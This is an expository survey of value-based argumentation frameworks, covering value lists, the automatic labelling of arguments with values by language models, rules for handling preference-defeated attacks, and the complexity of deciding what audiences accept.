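Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values reflect compatible motives and opposite values tend to conflict. A later version divides the circle into 19 values.

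Nobody wrote a general list with this dispute in mind, so nobody can have chosen its values to favour one side. A general list also lets a modeller compare one problem with another, and perhaps reuse an ordering that a person has already given. But it often fits badly. Three of the four speed camera values have a plausible place in Schwartz's list: life under security, compliance under conformity, and freedom under self-direction. The nearest value to the fourth, the budget, is power, which includes control over resources, but a government trying not to overspend isn't really seeking power. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, use the ten values to analyse debates and acknowledge that the list cannot cover every religious, ideological or culturally specific value.

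A list that is too coarse can also change the result. In Hal's case, a modeller using Schwartz's ten values might put both life and property under security. All four arguments would then have the same value, and Hal would lose his justification, as he did in Dung's framework.

The main reasons to keep the list short are practical. The four speed camera values had only 24 strict orderings, but ten values have 3,628,800 and Schwartz's 19 have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Few people could confidently rank 19 values, and a modeller would struggle to explain a decision that depended on the eleventh outranking the twelfth. A sensible compromise is to write a short list for the problem and then compare it with a general list to see what is missing.

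### Arguments that promote several values

The function val gives each argument exactly one value. An action can still promote two values, because the practical reasoning scheme gives it a separate argument for each. Speed cameras, for example, had PR1 for life and PR2 for compliance.

But the two arguments cannot combine their strength. If an audience ranks freedom above life and life above compliance, then NPR1, the objection that cameras reduce freedom, defeats both PR1 and PR2. The audience might think that life and compliance together outweigh freedom, but it has no way to express this.

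Merging PR1 and PR2 into one argument that promotes both values doesn't solve the problem, because the ordering only ranks individual values. If we give freedom a weight of 5, life 2 and compliance 1, freedom outweighs the other two together by 5 to 3. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, freedom loses by 5 to 4. Both sets of weights fit the same ordering, so the ordering doesn't determine whether NPR1 defeats the merged argument. We could compare only the highest-ranked value on each side, and freedom would win, but then promoting compliance as well as life would make no difference.

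Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, call this sort of fix ad hoc and propose a more general framework. They replace val with a function arg, which takes a value and returns the set of arguments that promote it, so an argument can promote several values or none. A preference for one value over another then becomes a comparison between two sets of arguments, which can be made in more than one way.

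Their example has three arguments and two values, red and blue. A promotes red, C promotes blue, and B promotes both. A and B attack each other, and B also attacks C. Suppose the audience prefers red to blue. Kaci and van der Torre's definitions give these results:

| Meaning of "red is preferred to blue" | Ranking of the arguments | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| every red argument beats every blue one | impossible, since B would have to beat itself | – |
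| the best red argument beats the best blue one | A above B and C | {A, C} |
| the worst red argument beats the worst blue one | A and B above C | {A, C} and {B} |

Bench-Capon's framework uses the meaning in the top row, which works as long as no argument promotes both values. If B promotes both, the audience has to choose one of the other two meanings, and that choice determines whether A is safe or only one of two defensible positions. Someone who says they prefer life to freedom has probably never considered which meaning they intend.

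A second choice is how to rank arguments when the audience hasn't ranked every value. Suppose that A, B and C promote one value each, that B and C attack each other, and that the audience has said only that it prefers A's value to B's. An "optimistic" method ranks each argument as high as the stated preferences allow, so C ranks level with A and defeats B. A "pessimistic" method ranks each argument as low as possible, so C ranks level with B and neither wins. Kaci and van der Torre show that either method can lead to more accepted arguments, depending on the attacks.

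The generalisation removes an artificial restriction, but it requires more from the audience than an ordering of values. When the scheme can generate a separate argument for each value, keeping one value per argument is usually simpler. A modeller who does this should check whether any losing option promotes several values that might together have outweighed the winning option.

### Values as personal thresholds

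In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) attach values to propositions instead of arguments or transitions, separately for each agent. Each agent has a value profile, which weights each value by importance. The agent also gives each proposition a weight on each value. It accepts a proposition only if the proposition's weight on every value is at least as high as that value's weight in the profile.

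The profile therefore works as a set of minimum standards. Someone who cares little about the taste of coffee will drink a good cup or a bad one, while someone who cares a lot will refuse the bad one. In a worked example, an agent gives value Q a weight of 1 and value P a weight of 2, and assesses four propositions:

| Proposition | Weight on Q (needs 1) | Weight on P (needs 2) | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
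| p1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | yes |

(The accompanying text says the agent is more demanding about value Q, but according to the numbers it is more demanding about P.) The agent then looks for actions that lead to states containing propositions it accepts and none that it rejects.

This approach can represent a disagreement that Bench-Capon's framework leaves out. In a VAF, all audiences share the function val, so they can disagree about how much privacy matters but not about whether an argument promotes it. Under Wyner and colleagues' approach, two agents can have the same profile and still disagree about a proposition because they assess it differently. They can also accept the same proposition for different reasons.

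The filter does not let values compensate for one another, so the agent would reject p1 for falling short on P however well it did on Q. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is strict and leave more lenient versions to other work. The filter also accepts any proposition whose weights the agent has left undetermined, and it can accept two propositions that cannot both be true. It is better suited to describing what an agent finds acceptable than to resolving a conflict between arguments.

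### Labelling arguments automatically

A large debate may contain thousands of arguments, too many for a modeller to label with values by hand. Researchers in language processing have built datasets for training programs to label them. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) extends a 2022 collection from 5,270 arguments to 9,324. The arguments come from six sources, including a European citizens' forum, an Indian discussion site and a collection of Islamic texts. Three crowdworkers answered a yes/no question about each argument for each of 54 values, which the researchers grouped into 20 categories based largely on Schwartz. An algorithm then merged the three sets of answers.

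In this dataset, 94% of the arguments have at least two values and only 18 have none. The instructions partly explain these figures, which makes them weaker evidence against assigning one value per argument. The crowdworkers had to say yes if somebody could use the value to justify the argument, even if the speaker was not relying on it. They also worked quickly, averaging 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument, or about three seconds per value, according to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), a study of subjectivity in these judgements. All the annotators had a Western background, although some of the texts were not Western.

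Early programs did poorly at finding values. On the 2022 collection, a standard classifier built on the language model BERT got about 92% of the yes/no labels right but found only 19% of the values present, averaged over all 54 values. Its accuracy was high because most values don't apply to most arguments, so "no" is usually the correct label. Later studies therefore report F1, which combines what share of the values a program assigns are correct with what share of the values present it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score over the values, so rare values count as much as common ones.

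The 2024 version of the task, which remains difficult, uses about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) report that a small model trained on the task reached a macro-F1 of 0.314 when given the surrounding document and notes defining the values. The best of three much larger language models, none of them trained on the task, reached 0.241 with such notes in the prompt and 0.216 without them. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were given no labelled examples, so Yeste and Rosso treat their scores as a minimum for what such models can do.

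Other results from 2026 look far better. Li and colleagues labelled arguments from Chinese debates with Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.64 when only asked for the labels. A system that also retrieved examples labelled by people and averaged several runs reached 0.82, although the human annotators had not chosen about a quarter of the labels it assigned. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked 20 language models to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models were right 68% of the time on average, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, was right 86% of the time.

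These higher scores come from easier tasks. About half of the sentences in the 2024 data express no value, and a program has to recognise that as well as choose among 19 labels. Chetvergov and colleagues used only texts that express a value, selected from those to which two other language models had given the same label, about a third of the texts that both had labelled. They treated that shared label as the correct answer. When two people labelled each text independently, they chose the same value only 62% of the time. Gemma's 86% therefore measures its agreement with other models on relatively clear cases, and does not show that it recognises values better than people do.

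Even a perfect score on the 2024 data would not be enough to build a VAF. The annotators recorded whether each value was "attained" or "constrained", which is close to the distinction between promoting and demoting. Yeste and Rosso merge the two labels because they only want to detect whether a value is present. An agent using their output could link cameras to freedom, but could not determine whether cameras promote or demote it.

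Knowing how the values are related helps only a little. In *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), Yeste and Rosso used Schwartz's circle to discourage a program from assigning opposite values to the same sentence. This made the labels more consistent with the theory but no more accurate.

### How labels go wrong

Some errors come from using two labels for one value. Half of the mistakes that Chetvergov and colleagues found were between neighbouring values on the circle, and many went mainly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts (such as demands for equal treatment) as benevolence (appeals to kindness), but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism.

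In a VAF, an error like this can make audiences disagree where they would otherwise agree. Suppose someone labels argument B (it is wrong to infringe property rights) with "ownership" and argument C (compensation prevents the infringement) with "property". An audience can then rank ownership above property and property above life. For this audience, C's attack on B fails and B defeats A, so audiences no longer all agree that Hal is justified. They disagree only because the modeller used two words for the same good.

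People can also choose a label because it will win. The government with the ordering B > L > F > C installs cameras because it ranks life above freedom. An opponent could say that NPR1 is really about life, because stalkers might get hold of the footage. NPR1 would then have the same value as PR1 and defeat it, and the government would do nothing. The new label depends on a factual claim that ought to be checked, but an agent that takes labels on trust won't check it. The critical question to ask is CQ4, whether the goal really promotes the stated value. Asking whether the value is legitimate doesn't help, since life plainly is. Language models can make a related mistake without any motive. In one of Yeste and Rosso's examples, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better, which the annotators labelled as conformity to rules. When given a note about the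 security of society, the program added that value as well, because it fit the topic.

People sometimes disagree about which value an argument promotes. In *Keeble v Hickergill*, an English case of 1707, Keeble lured ducks to a pond that he rented, and shot them to sell. Hickergill maliciously frightened them away with gunfire, and the court found for Keeble. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain, some scholars think he won because he was doing economically valuable work, and others because he was on his own land. The difference matters for *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, in which Pierson killed and carried off a fox that Post was hunting with hounds. Post can argue that killing vermin is useful work too, but he cannot rely on the precedent if Keeble won because of his land, since Post was not hunting on land of his own.

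## Deciding what a value preference does to an attack

Once each argument has a value, the hard case is an attack on an argument that the audience prefers to the attacker. *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2014) calls this a "critical" attack. Bench-Capon's framework deletes critical attacks, but a modeller could treat them in other ways, and the choice affects which arguments an audience accepts.

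### Four rules

Suppose that x attacks y, y does not attack x, and the audience prefers y. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare four rules for this situation:

- Removal: neither argument defeats the other.
- Reversal: y defeats x.
- Retention: x defeats y despite the preference.
- Doubling: each defeats the other.

There are only four ways to draw arrows between two arguments, so the list covers every possibility. If x and y attack each other, all four rules delete x's attack and keep y's, so the dispute over income tax has the same outcome under each rule.

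Let Att be the set of attacks, and let y ≻ x mean that the audience prefers y to x. Removal produces the defeats Def = {(x, y) ∈ Att : not y ≻ x}. For each one-way critical attack (x, y), reversal adds (y, x) to Def, retention restores (x, y), and doubling does both. The result is an ordinary Dung framework, and one computes its extensions as usual.

### Hal and Carla under each rule

Hal's case has three attacks, all one-way. B (it is wrong to infringe property rights) attacks A (Hal was justified), C (compensation prevents the infringement) attacks B, and D (nobody should die of poverty) attacks C. Since B and C share a value, C's attack on B is never critical. For the audience that ranks life first, the only critical attack is B's on A. For the audience that ranks property first, it is D's on C. The preferred extensions are:

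| Rule | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |
| Reversal | {A, D} | {A, C} |
| Retention | {B, D} | {B, D} |
| Doubling | {A, D} or {B, D} | {A, C} or {B, D} |

If the audience ranks life first, D has no attacker under any rule, so the audience accepts D, which defeats C. Whether it accepts A and B depends on the rule. Removal deletes the attack between them, so the audience accepts both. Under reversal A defeats B, and under retention B defeats A. Doubling makes them defeat each other, so the audience can defend either one but not both.

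When property ranks first, the outcome depends on how we treat D's attack on C. If we remove the attack, C and D both stand, and C defeats B, so A stands too. If we reverse it, C defeats both D and B, so only A and C stand. If we retain it, D defeats C, so B stands and defeats A. If we double it, so that C and D attack each other, either of the last two outcomes is possible.

Under both removal and reversal, Hal was justified whichever value ranks higher, and he owes compensation only if property ranks above life. But only reversal makes the life-first audience reject the principle that it is wrong to infringe property rights, and the property-first audience reject the principle that nobody should die of poverty.

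Retention gives both audiences the same result as Dung's framework without values. This happens in every graph without mutual attacks, because the rule then deletes nothing and the values have no effect. Doubling does use the values, but in Hal's case it leaves each audience with a dilemma. No argument is objectively acceptable under doubling, because {A, C} and {B, D} have no member in common.

### The objection to removal

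Amgoud and Vesic object that deleting an attack can make someone accept two arguments that contradict each other. In their example, an expert says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old says that Stradivari didn't make it. The child's argument attacks the expert's, but we have good reason to prefer the expert's. If we therefore delete the attack, nothing attacks either argument, and we accept both.

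The child's argument can then affect other conclusions. Suppose someone calls the violin uninteresting because it isn't solid, and someone else replies that it is very solid because Stradivari made it. The child's denial attacks this reply too. If our only preference is for the expert's argument over the child's, removal leaves the child's attack on the reply in place, so we end up accepting that the violin is uninteresting. Amgoud and Vesic object that one bad argument is defending another.

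An earlier paper, Amgoud and Vesic's *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, makes the point with logical formulas, which the following example puts into words. Someone believes that it rained, that the street is dry, and that if it rained, the street is wet. These beliefs cannot all be true, and the person is surest about the rain. The other two beliefs support an argument that it did not rain. This argument attacks the simple argument that it rained, because its conclusion contradicts the simple argument's premise. The simple argument does not attack it in return, because "it rained" does not by itself contradict either of the other two beliefs.

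Without preferences, this framework produces only consistent positions. If we add the preference and delete the critical attack, we get an inconsistent extension that contains all three beliefs and the conclusion that it did not rain.

Amgoud and Vesic argue that an attack records both that two arguments are incompatible and that one prevails over the other. A preference for the attacked argument corrects which one prevails, but deleting the attack also discards the incompatibility. Reversing the attack preserves it. In the rain example, reversal produces two positions, both of which include the rain. In one, the street is dry and the conditional is false, and in the other, the conditional is true and the street is wet. Amgoud and Vesic prove that under reversal no extension contains two arguments if one attacked the other in the original graph.

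Their earlier repair left the attacks unchanged and used both attacks and preferences to rank sets of arguments, taking the best sets as the extensions. The 2014 version combines reversal with a ranking of this kind. Suppose that {a, c} and {b, d} are both extensions after any reversals, and that we prefer a to b and c to d. Reversal cannot decide between the two sets, but the ranking can still select {a, c}, because each argument in {b, d} is worse than some argument in {a, c}.

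Amgoud and Vesic direct the violin example at all frameworks with preferences, including value-based ones. But both arguments in the example concern a fact, so in a VAF they would share the top value. The child's attack would then not be critical and would remain in the framework. The child's argument would win until someone answered it, because a VAF cannot represent the expert's greater reliability. This is a limitation, but not the contradiction that Amgoud and Vesic describe. Their objection applies to a VAF only where the two arguments promote different values.

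### Refuted or outweighed

Where the values differ, the dispute is partly about what "conflict-free" means. The set {A, B, D} is not conflict-free in Dung's sense, because B attacks A, but it is conflict-free in Bench-Capon's sense for the audience that ranks life first, because that audience prefers A's value to B's. Removing such attacks always satisfies Bench-Capon's definition but sometimes violates Dung's.

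A definition does not show that it is reasonable to accept A and B together. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend removal by arguing that reversal loses the difference between an argument that has been refuted and one that still stands but is outweighed. In Hal's case, C refutes B for the audience that ranks property first, by showing that compensation prevents the infringement. For the audience that ranks life first, B still stands but A outweighs it. Removal rejects B only for the property-first audience, while reversal rejects it for both.

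The choice between removal and reversal can change the reasons for a decision. The government that ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, installed speed cameras to save lives (PR1), despite the objection that they reduce freedom (NPR1). Under removal, NPR1 stays in the extension and still defeats PR2, the argument that cameras help enforce the speed limit. This is the right result, because this government ranks freedom above compliance. Under reversal, PR1 defeats NPR1, which leaves PR2 with no undefeated attacker, so the government accepts PR2 too. It still installs the cameras, but its stated reasons now include one that it considers too weak to justify the loss of freedom.

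Reversal gives the wrong answer to anyone who consults the extension to find out what this government would accept as a justification. One could reply that better compliance is a real bonus once the cameras are going up anyway, but PR2 is an argument for installing them.

Removing the attack also creates a practical problem, because the extension then contains both PR1, which concludes that the government should install cameras, and NPR1, which concludes that it should not. A program that treated every accepted conclusion as an instruction would be told both to install the cameras and not to. To use the result safely, it has to base its decision on the accepted arguments for acting and treat an overridden objection as a drawback of that decision.

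### Testing the rules on general principles

Kaci and colleagues have an example against reversal. A parent won't let a child watch television on a weekday evening because the child has classes, and the child replies that the classes have been cancelled. If the parent's arguments rank higher, reversal lets the original refusal defeat the news of the cancellation, although the parent has said nothing about it. Kaci and colleagues think that the parent should have to find a new argument. This is the motivation for retention, which ignores the preference instead of the attack. (A VAF reaches the same result by ranking fact first, since the child's reply is factual.)

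Kaci and colleagues also give an example against removal. Suppose that p attacks q, q attacks r, and r attacks p. Without preferences, nobody can accept any of the three. If the audience prefers q to p, removal deletes p's attack on q, so the audience accepts q, which defeats r. Since r was the only attacker of p, preferring q to p has led the audience to accept p as well. Under reversal and doubling the audience accepts only q, and under retention it accepts nothing. They see no reason to accept p, but a defender of removal could answer that q has defeated the only objection to it.

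Almost any rule has an awkward example, so Kaci and colleagues compare the rules on six general principles. The two that matter most here are conflict-freeness and "extension growth". Every rule except removal satisfies conflict-freeness in Dung's sense. Extension growth requires that adding preferences never takes away an argument that belonged to every extension. If a rule satisfies it, a program that asks someone about their preferences one at a time could report such arguments as conclusions early without having to withdraw them.

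None of the rules guarantees growth for preferred extensions. Kaci and colleagues therefore also consider the grounded extension, a more cautious set built by starting with the unattacked arguments and repeatedly adding whatever the set defends. They report that removal and retention guarantee growth for the grounded extension, but that reversal and doubling do not.

Kaci and colleagues' result for removal cannot be right, because Hal's case is a counterexample. Without preferences, the grounded extension is {B, D}. If property ranks above life, removal gives {A, C, D}, which no longer includes B. They reason that removal only shrinks the set of attacks, but deleting an attack can reinstate an argument that then defeats another. Here, deleting D's attack on C reinstates C, which defeats B.

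The mistake does not affect their recommendation that anyone who requires both principles should either use retention with grounded or complete extensions, or compute Dung's extensions first and use the preferences only to choose among them. In Hal's case, neither method lets values affect the outcome, because retention leaves the graph unchanged and Dung's framework has only one preferred extension to choose from.

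### When several arguments share a conclusion

PR1 and PR2 both conclude that the government should install cameras, so someone who only wants to know what to do may not care which argument is accepted. In *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation under a Claim-Centric View*, Bernreiter, Dvořák and colleagues examine how the four rules affect conclusions, which they call claims. They start from graphs in which arguments with the same claim attack the same arguments. Preferences can break this pattern because one argument for a claim may be stronger than another.

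In their main example, arguments a and a′ both support claim α and attack b, which supports claim β. Argument b attacks a but not a′. Without preferences, the only preferred extension is {a, a′}, so the only acceptable set of claims is {α}. Suppose that a and b promote the same value and a′ promotes a lesser one. Removal deletes the attack by a′ on b, so the preferred extensions become {a, a′} and {a′, b}, with claim sets {α} and {α, β}. This is odd because a preferred extension is supposed to be as large as possible, yet one acceptable set of claims now contains the other. Reversal gives the claim sets {α} and {β} instead.

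Bernreiter and colleagues prove that under retention, no set of claims from one preferred extension ever strictly contains the set from another. Removal, reversal and doubling all lack this guarantee. (The pair of sets that reversal gives in the example happens to be fine, but it fails on other graphs.)

They also study how hard it is to check whether some extension supports exactly a given set of claims. For preferred extensions, the problem is coNP-complete under reversal, retention and doubling. Under removal it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy and which computer scientists generally believe to be harder. For admissible sets, the check is NP-complete under removal and takes polynomial time under the other three rules.

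The difference arises because only removal can erase a conflict. Under the other rules, a program can collect every argument that supports one of the given claims, discard those that the collection attacks in the original graph, and then repeatedly discard any that the rest cannot defend. If the claims are jointly admissible, the remaining arguments form the largest admissible set that supports exactly those claims. Under removal, many competing sets may support the same claims, with no single largest one. But the choice among the four rules doesn't change how hard it is to decide whether one claim belongs to some preferred extension, or to all of them.

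These drawbacks of removal seldom matter in a VAF, because an audience that ranks all the values usually has only one preferred extension. With a single extension, there is no second set of claims for the first to contain, and a program can find the extension and list its claims. The drawbacks do matter when arguments with the same value attack one another in a cycle, as in the factual dispute over whether Carla has ample insulin, or when an audience leaves some values unranked.

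### Reversal with an argument behind it

Systems that build arguments from premises and rules also need a way to handle preferences. Some versions of ASPIC+, a widely used system of this kind, delete attacks from weaker arguments. ABA+, which Kristijonas Čyras and Francesca Toni presented in 2016, adds preferences between assumptions to assumption-based argumentation. In assumption-based argumentation, an argument uses rules to derive its conclusion from assumptions, and it attacks another argument by deriving the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions. If an attack relies on an assumption that ranks below the assumption it attacks, ABA+ reverses the attack instead of deleting it.

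Suppose an agent assumes that it rained and that the street is dry. It also has a rule that a dry street means no rain, so the assumption about the street attacks the assumption about the rain. Because the agent is surer of the rain, ABA+ reverses the attack, and the agent keeps the assumption that it rained and gives up the assumption that the street is dry.

Bernreiter and colleagues prove that their frameworks with reversal can represent every ABA+ framework that satisfies a condition called weak contraposition. Roughly, whenever weaker assumptions yield an argument against a stronger one, the rules must also allow an argument that uses the stronger one against one of the weaker ones. For example, if a dry street counts as evidence against rain, rain must also count as evidence against a dry street. When this condition holds, a reversed attack corresponds to an argument that someone could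 make.

Hal's case has no such argument. Hal may use Carla's property to save his life, but this does not imply that infringing property rights is acceptable in general. Reversing B's attack on A therefore adds an objection to B that nobody has made. The best reason for treating the two kinds of case differently seems to be that contradictory beliefs count as evidence against each other, whereas a more important value does not count as evidence against a less important one.

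### Arguing about the preference itself

Under all four rules, the preferences come from outside the graph, and nobody in the dispute can challenge them. Sanjay Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks (2009) include preferences in the graph by allowing an argument to attack an attack. In Amgoud and Vesic's version of the definition, an argument for preferring y to x attacks x's attack on y. An argument x defeats y relative to a set S of arguments if x attacks y and no member of S attacks that attack.

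To treat Hal's case in this way, we add argument L, that life matters more than property, and argument P, that property matters more than life. L attacks B's attack on A, P attacks D's attack on C, and L and P attack each other. The framework then has two preferred extensions, {A, B, D, L} and {A, C, D, P}. These are the same two results we get by removing attacks, except that each now includes the preference that produced it.

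The advantage is that the parties can then argue about the preference. Someone might argue that nobody can enjoy property without being alive, which attacks P. If nobody answers this argument, P is defeated and only the extension with L remains. An ordinary VAF would still include the property-first audience, because no argument in its graph can attack a value ordering.

We can rewrite an extended framework as an ordinary Dung framework by replacing each attack with a chain of arguments. For B's attack on A, we add two arguments, "B is rejected" and "B defeats A". B attacks the first, the first attacks the second, and the second attacks A. If B stands, "B is rejected" falls, "B defeats A" stands and A falls, just as before. L, which used to attack B's attack on A, now attacks the argument "B defeats A". Doing this for all three attacks turns the six arguments into twelve.

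In the rewritten graph, the life-first position contains A, B, D, L, "D defeats C" and "C is rejected". None of these attacks another, so the position is conflict-free even in Dung's sense. Anyone who holds it accepts both A and B but denies that B defeats A. But the rewriting does not resolve Amgoud and Vesic's deeper worry, because if we treated the rain example in the same way, we would still accept both that it rained and that it did not.

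### Which treatment to use

Removal suits disputes about what to do, where the losing consideration keeps some force. It lets the life-first audience say that property rights still matter even though Hal was justified, and it shows the government what it gives up by using cameras. Reversal suits arguments about what is true when the preference measures reliability, because the conclusions an agent accepts must then be true together. It may also be the safer choice for an agent that passes its conclusions directly to another program, where nobody will interpret an overridden objection.

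Retention suits attacks that no preference should override, such as the news that classes have been cancelled. For values to count under this rule as well, the modeller has to draw each conflict of values as a mutual attack. Doubling is mainly useful for finding cases that a person should review, since it leaves a choice open where a preference conflicts with an attack. If people disagree about the preferences and want to argue about them, an extended framework is worth the extra arguments.

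Modellers can make this choice without noticing, by the way they draw the attacks. The arguments of Luo and colleagues' robot attack each other, so all four rules would reject its objection about stepping into water. To keep such an objection without giving up the plan, a modeller has to make its attack on the plan one-way and use removal.

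## Computing what one audience or every audience accepts

Hal's case and the speed cameras were small enough to work out by hand, but a program needs a method for any graph. For a single audience there is a fast one. Finding out whether any audience, or every audience, accepts an argument is much harder, although some kinds of graph make it easy. (These results are for attack removal, the treatment in Bench-Capon's own framework.)

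### The procedure for one audience

Bench-Capon computes an audience's preferred extension as follows:

1. Delete every attack that fails for the audience.
2. Accept every argument that now has no attacker.
3. Remove every argument that an accepted argument attacks, together with the removed argument's own attacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every argument is either accepted or removed.

*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives an example with six arguments about a city development project. Arguments a and b concern sustainability (S), c and d concern economics (E), and e and f concern traffic (T). The example gives them no other content. Argument b attacks a, a attacks d and e, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c.

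For an audience that ranks traffic first, then economics, then sustainability, both of a's attacks fail. This leaves e and f without attackers, so the audience accepts them. Since f defeats c, we remove c, which leaves d without an attacker. The audience therefore accepts d, which defeats b, the only attacker of a. The audience then accepts a as well, so the preferred extension is {a, d, e, f}. The running time of this procedure grows linearly with the number of arguments and attacks.

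### Why the result is unique

If the audience ranks all the values and no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, the procedure finds the only preferred extension. The following proof is based on one in Paul Dunne's *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*.

Suppose a cycle survives step 1. Each attack in it succeeds, so the audience does not rank any target's value above its attacker's. Because the ordering is complete, each attacker's value ranks at least as high as its target's. The values therefore never rise in rank as we follow the attacks round the cycle, and they can't fall either, because we end where we started. So all the arguments in the cycle have the same value, which contradicts the assumption.

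The graph therefore has no cycles after step 1. A finite graph without cycles always contains an argument with no attacker, because tracing attackers backwards must eventually stop. So step 2 always has an argument to accept, and the procedure never involves a choice. Every preferred extension must contain the unattacked arguments and exclude any argument they defeat. It must then contain the arguments this leaves without attackers, and so on.

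Bench-Capon's original proof picks the least preferred value in a cycle and shows that an attack from an argument with that value must fail. But there may be no least preferred value if the audience has not ranked them all. His definition of an audience allows this, and an attack between unranked values succeeds. In the dispute over income tax, an audience with no preference between equality and enterprise therefore has two preferred extensions, even though the cycle contains two values. If three arguments with three unranked values attack each other in a ring, the audience can accept none of them. The procedure cannot complete step 2 in either case, so an agent that knows only part of its user's ordering cannot rely on it.

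### Checking every ordering

The city example has three values and so six complete orderings:

| Ordering | Attacks that fail | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| S > E > T | d on b, f on c | b, c, e, f |
| S > T > E | d on b | b, d, e, f |
| E > S > T | a on d, f on c | b, c, e, f |
| E > T > S | a on d, a on e, f on c | b, c, e, f |
| T > S > E | a on e, d on b | b, d, e, f |
| T > E > S | a on d, a on e | a, d, e, f |

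Every argument is acceptable to at least one audience, but only e and f are acceptable to all six. Running the procedure six times is easy, but the number of orderings grows factorially with the number of values, so this soon becomes impractical. Fifteen values have about 1.3 trillion orderings, and Dunne says that frameworks with fifteen or more values arise naturally.

A better method might skip most of the orderings, but it is unlikely to be fast on every graph. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, prove that deciding subjective acceptance is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer always has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is an ordering, and running the procedure once checks it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves any of them in time polynomial in the size of the input.

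The proof of hardness uses another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT. This asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "x or y or not z". Dunne and Bench-Capon turn any such list into a framework:

- For each variable x there are four arguments in a ring, in which p attacks q, q attacks r, r attacks s, and s attacks p. Arguments p and r have the value "x true", and q and s have the value "x false".
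- Each clause becomes an argument. If the clause contains x, p attacks it, and if the clause contains "not x", q attacks it.
- Every clause argument attacks a final argument, Φ, and has the same value as Φ.

An audience that ranks "x true" above "x false" accepts p and r and rejects q and s. The opposite ranking reverses this, so ordering each variable's pair of values sets that variable to true or false. An audience accepts Φ only if each clause argument is defeated, which requires at least one true entry in every clause. If some assignment achieves this, an audience can order the pairs to match it and rank the value of Φ last, so that all the necessary attacks succeed. Some audience therefore accepts Φ exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied together, and a fast method for subjective acceptance would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

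The construction for objective acceptance adds one more argument, which has the same value as Φ and is attacked only by Φ. Every audience accepts the new argument exactly when no audience accepts Φ, that is, when the clauses cannot all be satisfied together. Objective acceptance is therefore coNP-complete. coNP is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check.

The difference affects how easily a user can check a program's answer. If the program reports that some audience accepts an argument, it can show that audience's ordering of the values, and the user can check it in one run. If it reports that not every audience accepts the argument, it can show the ordering of an audience that rejects it. But claims that every audience accepts an argument, or that none does, cover all the orderings, and in general there may be no short proof of either.

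Finding out which preference a disagreement depends on is also hard. Dunne and Bench-Capon call a preference for one value over another "critical" for an argument if some audience with that preference accepts the argument and no audience with the opposite preference does. In the city example, ranking economics above traffic is critical for c. No single preference is critical for b, because only one of the six orderings rejects it. Deciding whether a preference is critical combines a question in NP with one in coNP, and is probably harder than either. Dunne and Bench-Capon doubt that the search is usually worth the effort, but add that a real dispute involves few audiences, so a program can check each one directly.

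### Lines of argument

Sometimes the answer follows from the shape of the graph, and there is no need to try any orderings. Bench-Capon traces attackers backwards from the argument in question and groups them into chains, which are runs of arguments with the same value. He stops before a value repeats, because a distant attack has an effect only if each chain's value ranks above the value of the chain it attacks, and a repeated value would have to rank above itself. The chains up to that point form a "line of argument".

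All the attacks within a chain succeed, so if the first argument is accepted, the second is defeated, the third is accepted, and so on. A chain of even length ends with a defeated argument, which does not affect the next chain. The last argument in a chain of odd length is accepted, and if its value ranks above the next chain's, it reverses the status of every argument in that chain.

If no argument has more than one attacker, whether audiences accept an argument depends on the chains in its line and its position in its own chain. When the line contains an odd chain besides the argument's own, some audiences accept the argument and others reject it. Otherwise, every audience accepts it if its position in its own chain is odd, and no audience does if the position is even.

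In Hal's case, the argument that he was justified (A) forms a chain by itself. It is preceded by a chain of two property arguments, C and B. The next argument, D, promotes life, as A does, so the line stops there. Every audience accepts A because it is in an odd position in its chain and the preceding chain has an even number of arguments. Christie could therefore add D without endangering the case for Hal.

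The rule also works for cycles. Suppose x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x, where x and y are red and z is blue. None of them is accepted in Dung's framework. But z forms a chain of one, and the red chain before it has length two, so every audience accepts z. An audience that prefers red accepts {x, z}, and one that prefers blue accepts {y, z}. In a cycle of two red arguments followed by two blue ones, every audience accepts the first argument of each pair and rejects the second. If the colours alternate instead, each audience accepts the two arguments of its preferred colour.

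The two audiences in the three-argument cycle accept z for different reasons. The red audience relies on x to defeat y, while for the blue audience y's attack on z fails. Dunne's *Uncontested Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation* therefore proposes a stricter standard. An argument is "uncontested" if it belongs to a set of objectively acceptable arguments that is admissible in Dung's original sense, without using any value ordering. Argument z fails this test because {z} cannot defend itself against y. In the city example f passes and e fails, because e depends on b to defeat a, and b is not acceptable to everyone. In Hal's case D passes and A fails. The stricter standard is useful when people must agree on the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

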